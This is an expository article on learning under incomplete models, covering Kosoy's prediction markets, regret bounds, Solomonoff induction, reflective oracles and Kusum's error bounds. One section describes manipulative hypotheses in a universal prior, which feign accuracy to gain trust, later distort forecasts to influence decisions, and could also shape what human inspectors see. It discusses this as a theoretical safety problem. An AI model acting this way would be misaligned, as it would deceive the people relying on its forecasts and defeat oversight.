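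This rule explains the preference for known odds. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the chance of red is known only to lie between 40% and 60%. Under the rule, the bet is worth $40, and so is a bet on black, but either bet is worth $50 if the urn is known to be half red. Randomizing can remove this $10 penalty, because someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a color wins half the time whatever the urn contains, which makes the gamble worth $50.

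One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown, while the split between them changes unpredictably and may respond to the lights. Ordinary bandit theory needs a fixed distribution of outcomes for each setting, and the adversarial version needs the reward to depend on the settings in a regular way. Neither condition holds here. The algorithm only has to learn the average traffic levels, and it can prepare for the worst possible split.

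Regret here is the reward the best arm guarantees over N rounds minus the expected reward the agent's method guarantees. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The constant depends on the dimension of the space of hypotheses and on a few geometric quantities, including one that measures the angle between the sets and the boundary of the possible outcomes. If there is a clear enough gap between the best arm and the others, the regret grows only logarithmically.

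These bounds require each hypothesis to fix some expected values exactly, as the traffic example does. Hypotheses that state inequalities, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7", can be much harder to act on. For one family of them, Kosoy proves that every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions that describe an arm. The exponent is 1/3 for D = 4 and 0.9 for D = 21, so learning can be extremely slow in high dimensions. The 2017 forecaster, by contrast, converges to both kinds of model.

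*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows any convex sets and again uses a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some wealth, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds come from minimizing a convex function, in line with Kosoy's 2017 proposal for making forecasts easier to compute. A bettor whose model is true gains whenever the odds are far from the model, and its wealth can never exceed the total.

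For a finite list, this argument gives an explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the market's estimates and a true model add up to at most

ln(2 × number of models / δ)

over any number of rounds T, averaging over the agent's random choice of action in each round. The distance here is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, whose square is at most 1. For a thousand models and δ = 0.01, the sum is at most 12.2. The average squared distance can therefore be 0.1 or more in at most 122 rounds. Theorem 1 has no comparable bound.

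Accurate estimates in this sense don't guarantee good decisions, because the true model may not fully specify the reward. In an example from the paper, a true model guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps estimating 0.9. The estimate never contradicts the model, but it may lead the agent to prefer this arm to one with a reward of 0.85. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which gains when rewards fall short of the estimates. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, it limits the total overestimate to about 470. An overestimate of 0.1 in every round would add up to 1,000, so the market can't keep overestimating by that much.

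Some problems in this framework are not learnable. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up under models that nearly fit its current estimate. If good estimates are available and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the fit becomes closer, the agent can learn, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than some power of T with an exponent below 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this.

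Their method improves the earlier bound for Kosoy's bandits, reducing its dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. It also covers tasks with several steps. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is roughly at most √(H²S³AT), whereas the bound for an earlier algorithm grows as T^(2/3). The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Each episode also starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover an agent in a single unending environment, where a mistake can have permanent effects.

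Several models may be true here too, and the agent then gets the strongest of their guarantees. If one true model implies a reward of at least 0.5 from some arm and another implies at least 0.7 from a different arm, an agent with low regret on both earns about 0.7 a round or more in the long run. If the only true model doesn't constrain any arm's reward, the guarantee gives no useful lower bound on what the agent earns.

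### Hypotheses that manipulate the forecaster

A commenter in the same 2017 discussion worried that some hypotheses might manipulate the forecaster. A very broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, includes programs that simulate intelligent agents. Such an agent might predict accurately until the forecaster trusts it, then distort a forecast to influence a decision based on that forecast. The commenter called this the malignity of the universal prior and thought a universal prior over incomplete models would have the same problem.

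Kosoy agreed that incomplete models didn't seem to help, and the design of the market suggests why. A gambler's budget limits its losses but lets it bet its past winnings, so a gambler that has earned 1,000 through accurate bets can use that money to push a single price far from the truth. It loses money each time, which limits how often it can do this, but one distorted forecast at the wrong moment may be enough. An incomplete hypothesis can also place no bets, and so keep its whole budget, until that moment.

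Kosoy estimated that no solution existed at this level of abstraction, and that it was better to design a well-informed prior for the part of the system that learns what people value, perhaps using knowledge of neurobiology. The commenter replied that the problem also arises for an AI's beliefs about its environment and about mathematics, where there was no similar proposal. The commenter compared Kosoy's approach to the views of the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who also expects people to learn from inspecting an AI's beliefs and from experience with weaker systems. Kosoy doubted that either would help much. The beliefs would be hard to present in a form that people could understand, and an attacker able to manipulate them could also shape what an inspector sees. Weaker systems would reveal little, because the problem appears only when a system can reason in detail about possible superintelligences,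 and the first system able to do that might already be superintelligent.

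## A Bayesian predictor that also learns incomplete models

A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to forecast every bit, so it can lose weight on bits that its rule doesn't cover. Kosoy avoided this with a market. Another way is to let the hypothesis use the mixture's own forecast for those bits. In 2026, Kusum proved that a version of Solomonoff induction built on this idea learns a large class of incomplete models, and gave a bound on its errors.

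### How ordinary Solomonoff induction misses the copying rule

Solomonoff's mixture can't contain exactly the computable measures, because no program can list them all without also listing programs that get stuck. Solomonoff and Levin's version therefore includes every program that reads random bits and prints a sequence, even if the program stops printing. This mixture, M, loses some probability at each step. After some history, it might give 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the sequence ends there. Solomonoff also proposed a normalized version, which divides both probabilities by their total, 0.9, to get 2/3 and 1/3.

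Most results about Solomonoff induction hold with or without normalization, but the copying rule is an exception. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane first build a string z after which the sequence is unlikely to continue under M. Starting from the empty string and a chosen number n, they compute increasingly accurate lower estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one possible next bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, they append the other bit. Each step excludes at least 2⁻ⁿ of the weight, so the string eventually stops growing, and neither continuation then has M above 2⁻ⁿ. But z itself has weight at least a constant divided by n², because a short program containing only n and this procedure prints z and then runs forever without printing anything else. For n = 30, the probability that the sequence continues after z is at most about 0.0000017 times a constant.

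They join such strings for larger and larger n and then print every bit twice. The doubled sequence obeys the copying rule, but at infinitely many copies M gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. M's probability for the wrong bit still tends to zero, and M assigns the rest to the sequence ending just before the copy.

The normalized version does learn the copying rule, and every other rule in which a program that always halts either predicts the next bit with certainty or abstains. The proof compares the weight of programs that break the rule with the weight of all programs that fit the sequence. A program that breaks the rule can stop at its first violation, because its later output doesn't matter. This limits the weight of such programs to a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest description of the history so far. A theorem by Lempp, Miller,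 Ng and Turetsky implies that 2⁻ᴷ becomes negligible compared with M on every infinite sequence.

The argument gives no rate of convergence and doesn't cover rules that involve chance, such as "the second bit copies the first 90% of the time." Lattimore and colleagues left both questions open.

### Hypotheses that adopt the mixture's forecast

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, noticed in November 2015 that hypotheses with access to the overall forecast can abstain by deferring to it, according to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. A small example shows how much this helps. The bits come in pairs and are all 0, as in the example where the two-model mixture never learned. The new mixture has three hypotheses with equal weights:

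- The second bit copies the first, and the first bit has whatever probability the mixture gives it.
- The first bit is 0, and the second bit has whatever probability the mixture gives it.
- Every bit is a fair coin flip.

Let p be the mixture's probability that the first bit is 0. Since the first hypothesis adopts p, the mixture's forecast has to satisfy

p = ⅓ × p + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½,

which gives p = ¾. When the bit turns out to be 0, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own probability for 0 divided by the mixture's. For the first hypothesis this factor is 1, so it neither gains nor loses weight on a bit about which it has no opinion.

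| Pair | Probability that the first bit is 0 | Probability that the second bit copies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.977 |

Both probabilities tend to 1, while the earlier mixture stayed at 3/4 and 2/3 forever. Without the fair coin, the mixture would give both rules probability 1 from the start, as the market does when every model on its list is true.

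The method also works for intervals. Suppose one hypothesis raises the mixture's forecast to 0.7 whenever it is lower, and another lowers it to 0.4 whenever it is higher. With equal weights, the forecast is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, the same price that the two gamblers with these thresholds reached in the market.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't include such hypotheses, because they would have to compute its forecasts, which are only limit-computable. As *Solomonoff induction* explains, a program can produce estimates that converge to the forecast, but it can't tell how close they are at any given time. Chiang and Wyeth argue in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior* that the ordinary predictor can therefore make only weak use of sleeping experts, which are rules that predict at some steps and abstain at others.

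The equation for p also doesn't always have a solution. It has one if every hypothesis responds continuously to the forecast. But a hypothesis could give outcome 1 a probability of 1 when the mixture's forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. If that hypothesis has all the weight, no forecast satisfies the equation.

### Reflective oracles

Letting hypotheses use a more powerful computer doesn't solve the problem. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that Solomonoff induction needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that identifies programs that run forever, but its hypotheses can't use one. If the hypotheses could, the predictor would need a stronger device, and so on.

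Reflective oracles end this regress by using randomness. A query to the oracle is a question of the form "Does program T output 1 after history σ with probability greater than p?" T may itself use random bits and query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer would always be wrong. But when the probability is exactly 0.3, the oracle may answer randomly. If it answers yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Randomness at the threshold serves the same purpose as continuous bets in the market. Garrabrant recalls that Jessica Taylor suggested continuity for logical induction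 by analogy with reflective oracles.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle behaves as if the probability of 1 were some number between 0.5 and 0.8. Every program then defines a proper probability measure, so no normalization is needed. A binary search that asks the oracle about p = ½, then ¼ or ¾, finds any of these probabilities to within a thousandth in ten queries.

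Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an algorithm for a universal predictor over all the measures that programs with a given reflective oracle define. Kusum uses this predictor, ξ. For every measure ν in the class and every string σ, it satisfies

ξ(σ) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾ ν(σ),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The predictor also belongs to the class itself, so any program with access to the oracle can compute its forecasts as accurately as needed and use them.

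One of Kosoy's objections to reflective oracles, in the forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, was that it wasn't clear which realistic environments would benefit from them, apart from those with several agents. Kusum's theorem partly answers this, since reflective oracles help with any stream that follows a computable partial rule, even one that contains no other agent.

### A rival that corrects each forecast

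Kusum's main theorem covers models that give computable lower and upper bounds, l(σ) and u(σ), on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history σ. For the copying rule, both bounds equal the bit just seen when a copy is due. Otherwise, l(σ) is 0 and u(σ) is 1.

The proof compares ξ with a rival ν that uses the forecasts of ξ but moves each one to the nearest point of the allowed interval:

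ν(1 | σ) = max{ l(σ), min{ ξ(1 | σ), u(σ) } }.

If the interval is 0.7 to 1, the rival changes a forecast of 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves a forecast of 0.8 alone. A program for the rival needs only the program for the bounds plus a fixed set of instructions, so the rival belongs to the class. Let K be the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C the length of everything else. Then ξ(σ) ≥ 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ᶜ⁾ ν(σ) for every string σ. As with any mixture, this limits the rival's total advantage in log loss, here to K + C bits on every sequence:

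Σ ln [ ν(next bit) / ξ(next bit) ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

The next step shows that the rival gains on average if the model is true. Let p be the forecast of ξ, q the rival's forecast and r the true probability that the next bit is 1. The rival's expected gain is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If p is below the interval, q is the lower bound and r is at least q. The expected gain increases with r, so it is smallest when r = q, where it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. This divergence is at least 2(q − p)² by Pinsker's inequality. The argument is symmetric if p is above the interval.

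With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, the rival's expected gain is 0.082 if the true probability is 0.7 and 0.252 if it is 0.9. Both are above 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If the true probability is 0.5, the model is false and the rival loses 0.087 on average, so the argument gives no reason to move the forecast.

Let d be the distance between the forecast and the interval at each step. Adding up the expected gains over all steps gives Kusum's bound, which holds for every true environment μ that satisfies the model:

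2 E_μ[ Σ d² ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

The sum of d² is therefore finite with probability 1, so the forecasts converge to the interval.

The ratio ν(σ)/ξ(σ) is also the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and, in every round, splits all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the rival's forecast, at prices set by ξ. If the price of a 1 is 0.5 and the rival's forecast is 0.7, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 after a 1 and by 0.6 after a 0. The inequality above caps this wealth at 2ᴷ⁺ᶜ dollars, much as the market's weights cap a gambler's winnings.

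### How many bad forecasts the bound allows

If K + C is 100 bits, the expected sum of d² is at most 34.7. Each forecast that misses the interval by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,470. The limit is about 870 for misses of more than 0.2 and about 347,000 for misses of more than 0.01. The 100 bits are only an illustration, because the proof doesn't give a value for C, which depends on the oracle, the predictor and the programming language.

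The bound limits the expected number of misses, so an unlucky sequence can have more. By Markov's inequality, the chance of more than 34,700 misses above 0.1 is less than 10%. The bound also doesn't limit when the misses happen.

For rules without randomness, the inequality before the expectation is taken gives a stronger result that holds on every sequence obeying the rule. At each copy, the rival assigns the correct bit probability 1, so its advantage is −log₂ of the probability that ξ assigned to that bit. With K + C = 100, ξ can assign a correct copy probability ½ or less at most 100 times. By the same inequality, the probabilities that ξ assigns to wrong copies sum to at most (K + C) ln 2. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalized predictor has a bound of this kind.

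Kusum's theorem also applies to rules that involve chance, where l and u are equal at the steps the rule covers. For example, if the second bit of each pair copies the first 90% of the time, the predictor's probability of a copy converges to 0.9, no matter how the first bits are generated. This answers Lattimore and colleagues' question for the reflective predictor, but not for the normalized one.

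A program for a rule that starts late is only slightly longer than one for a rule that starts immediately. Describing "the copying rule holds from pair N on" takes roughly log₂ N extra bits to specify N, or about 20 for a typical number near a million, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends.

The comparison method gives some guarantees even when no model is true. Suppose the predictor gives the next bit a 65% chance of being 1 in many different rounds, and 80% of those bits are 1s. Consider a rival that multiplies the probability of a 1 in these rounds by 1.175 and that of a 0 by 0.675. It gains about 0.05 per round on average, so with K + C = 100 this can continue for only about 1,400 rounds. Kusum uses rivals of this type to prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it makes infinitely many forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the frequency of 1s in those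 rounds approaches that range. (The proof gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range, and the total weight must grow without limit.)

### Events further ahead

Kusum extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits, for a fixed m. For example, a model might require that after every history, the next ten bits contain at least three 1s with probability at least 0.6. If the predictor gives this event a probability of only 0.4, the rival raises it to 0.6 by multiplying the probability of every ten-bit block in the event by 1.5 and that of every other block by ⅔.

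The rival makes such corrections once per block, since overlapping blocks could conflict. The proof therefore uses m rivals, whose blocks start at different positions, and together they cover every step. Each rival needs up to ⌈log₂ m⌉ extra bits to specify where its blocks start. The new bound is

2 E_μ[ Σ d² ] ≤ m (K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2,

where d is now the distance between the event's probability and its allowed interval. With K + C = 100 and m = 10, the expected number of misses above 0.1 is at most about 36,000, roughly ten times as many as for the next bit.

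### The mixture and the market compared

| | Kosoy's forecaster | Kusum's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Models | any countable list of convex sets | all computable intervals for the next bit or for one event within m bits |
| Observations | finite sets, intervals of real numbers and other compact spaces | bits, with an extension to finite sets |
| Speed | no rate in Theorem 1 | bound on the expected sum of squared misses |
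| Horizon | set in advance by the choice of metrics | any fixed m, with the same predictor |
| Forecasts over time | may be inconsistent | conditional probabilities of one measure |
| Main obstacle to computing it | a fixed point at every step | a reflective oracle |

Kosoy's theorem covers far more models than Kusum's. For example, it covers the rule "after every history, the next two bits are at least as likely to be 10 as 01", which defines a convex set. Kusum's theorem doesn't cover this rule because it compares two probabilities without confining either one to a given interval. Kusum's theorem also doesn't cover models of real-valued observations.

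For models that both theorems cover, both forecasts converge, but Kusum's result is more informative because it also limits the errors along the way. It has another advantage for streams that satisfy several models. With three possible observations, a forecast can be close to each of two models but far from everything they jointly allow. This can't happen with intervals for the next bit, because a forecast's distance to the overlap of two intervals is the larger of its distances to each interval.

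The Bayesian predictor also does somewhat better on the distant future. Theorem 1 allows a forecaster to give probability zero to the event that the copying rule never fails, but the predictor ξ always gives it at least 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ᶜ⁾. This is because the rival gives the event probability 1 after any history that obeys the rule, and the dominance inequality extends from finite strings to all events. If K + c is 100 bits, the bound is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the argument doesn't show that the probability tends to 1.

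Kusum's result concerns a different predictor, so it doesn't prove Kosoy's 2017 conjecture that the market satisfies a cumulative bound. But the market does satisfy a similar bound if its list includes the reinvesting gamblers from the earlier argument about squared error. Suppose such a gambler's rule always predicts the point of the model's interval nearest to the price. If the model is true, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by at least d²/4 per round on average. With the halving weights, the tenth gambler's wealth can't exceed 4,097, so once it has joined the market, the expected sum of d² is at most 4 ln 4,097, or about 33. Kosoy's construction uses only bets of bounded size, for which no such bound is known.

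Neither method gives a practical algorithm for learning every computable rule. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of ½ or less produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. A market whose list contains every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable too. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate ξ, but it can't determine when an estimate is good enough to use. Kosoy considered uncomputability the least serious objection to reflective oracles, because versions with limited computing power seemed plausible.

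Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for idealized agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. For a short list of interval models about the next bit, however, a Bayesian mixture doesn't need an oracle. Each hypothesis moves the mixture's forecast to the nearest point of its interval, and a fair coin on the list ensures that the equation for the forecast has exactly one solution. Binary search finds it, as in defensive forecasting. The mixture dominates each hypothesis in proportion to its starting weight w, so Kusum's argument gives

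2 E_μ[ Σ d² ] ≤ ln(1/w)

for every true model, with no unknown constant. With a thousand hypotheses of equal weight, the expected number of misses above 0.1 is at most about 345.
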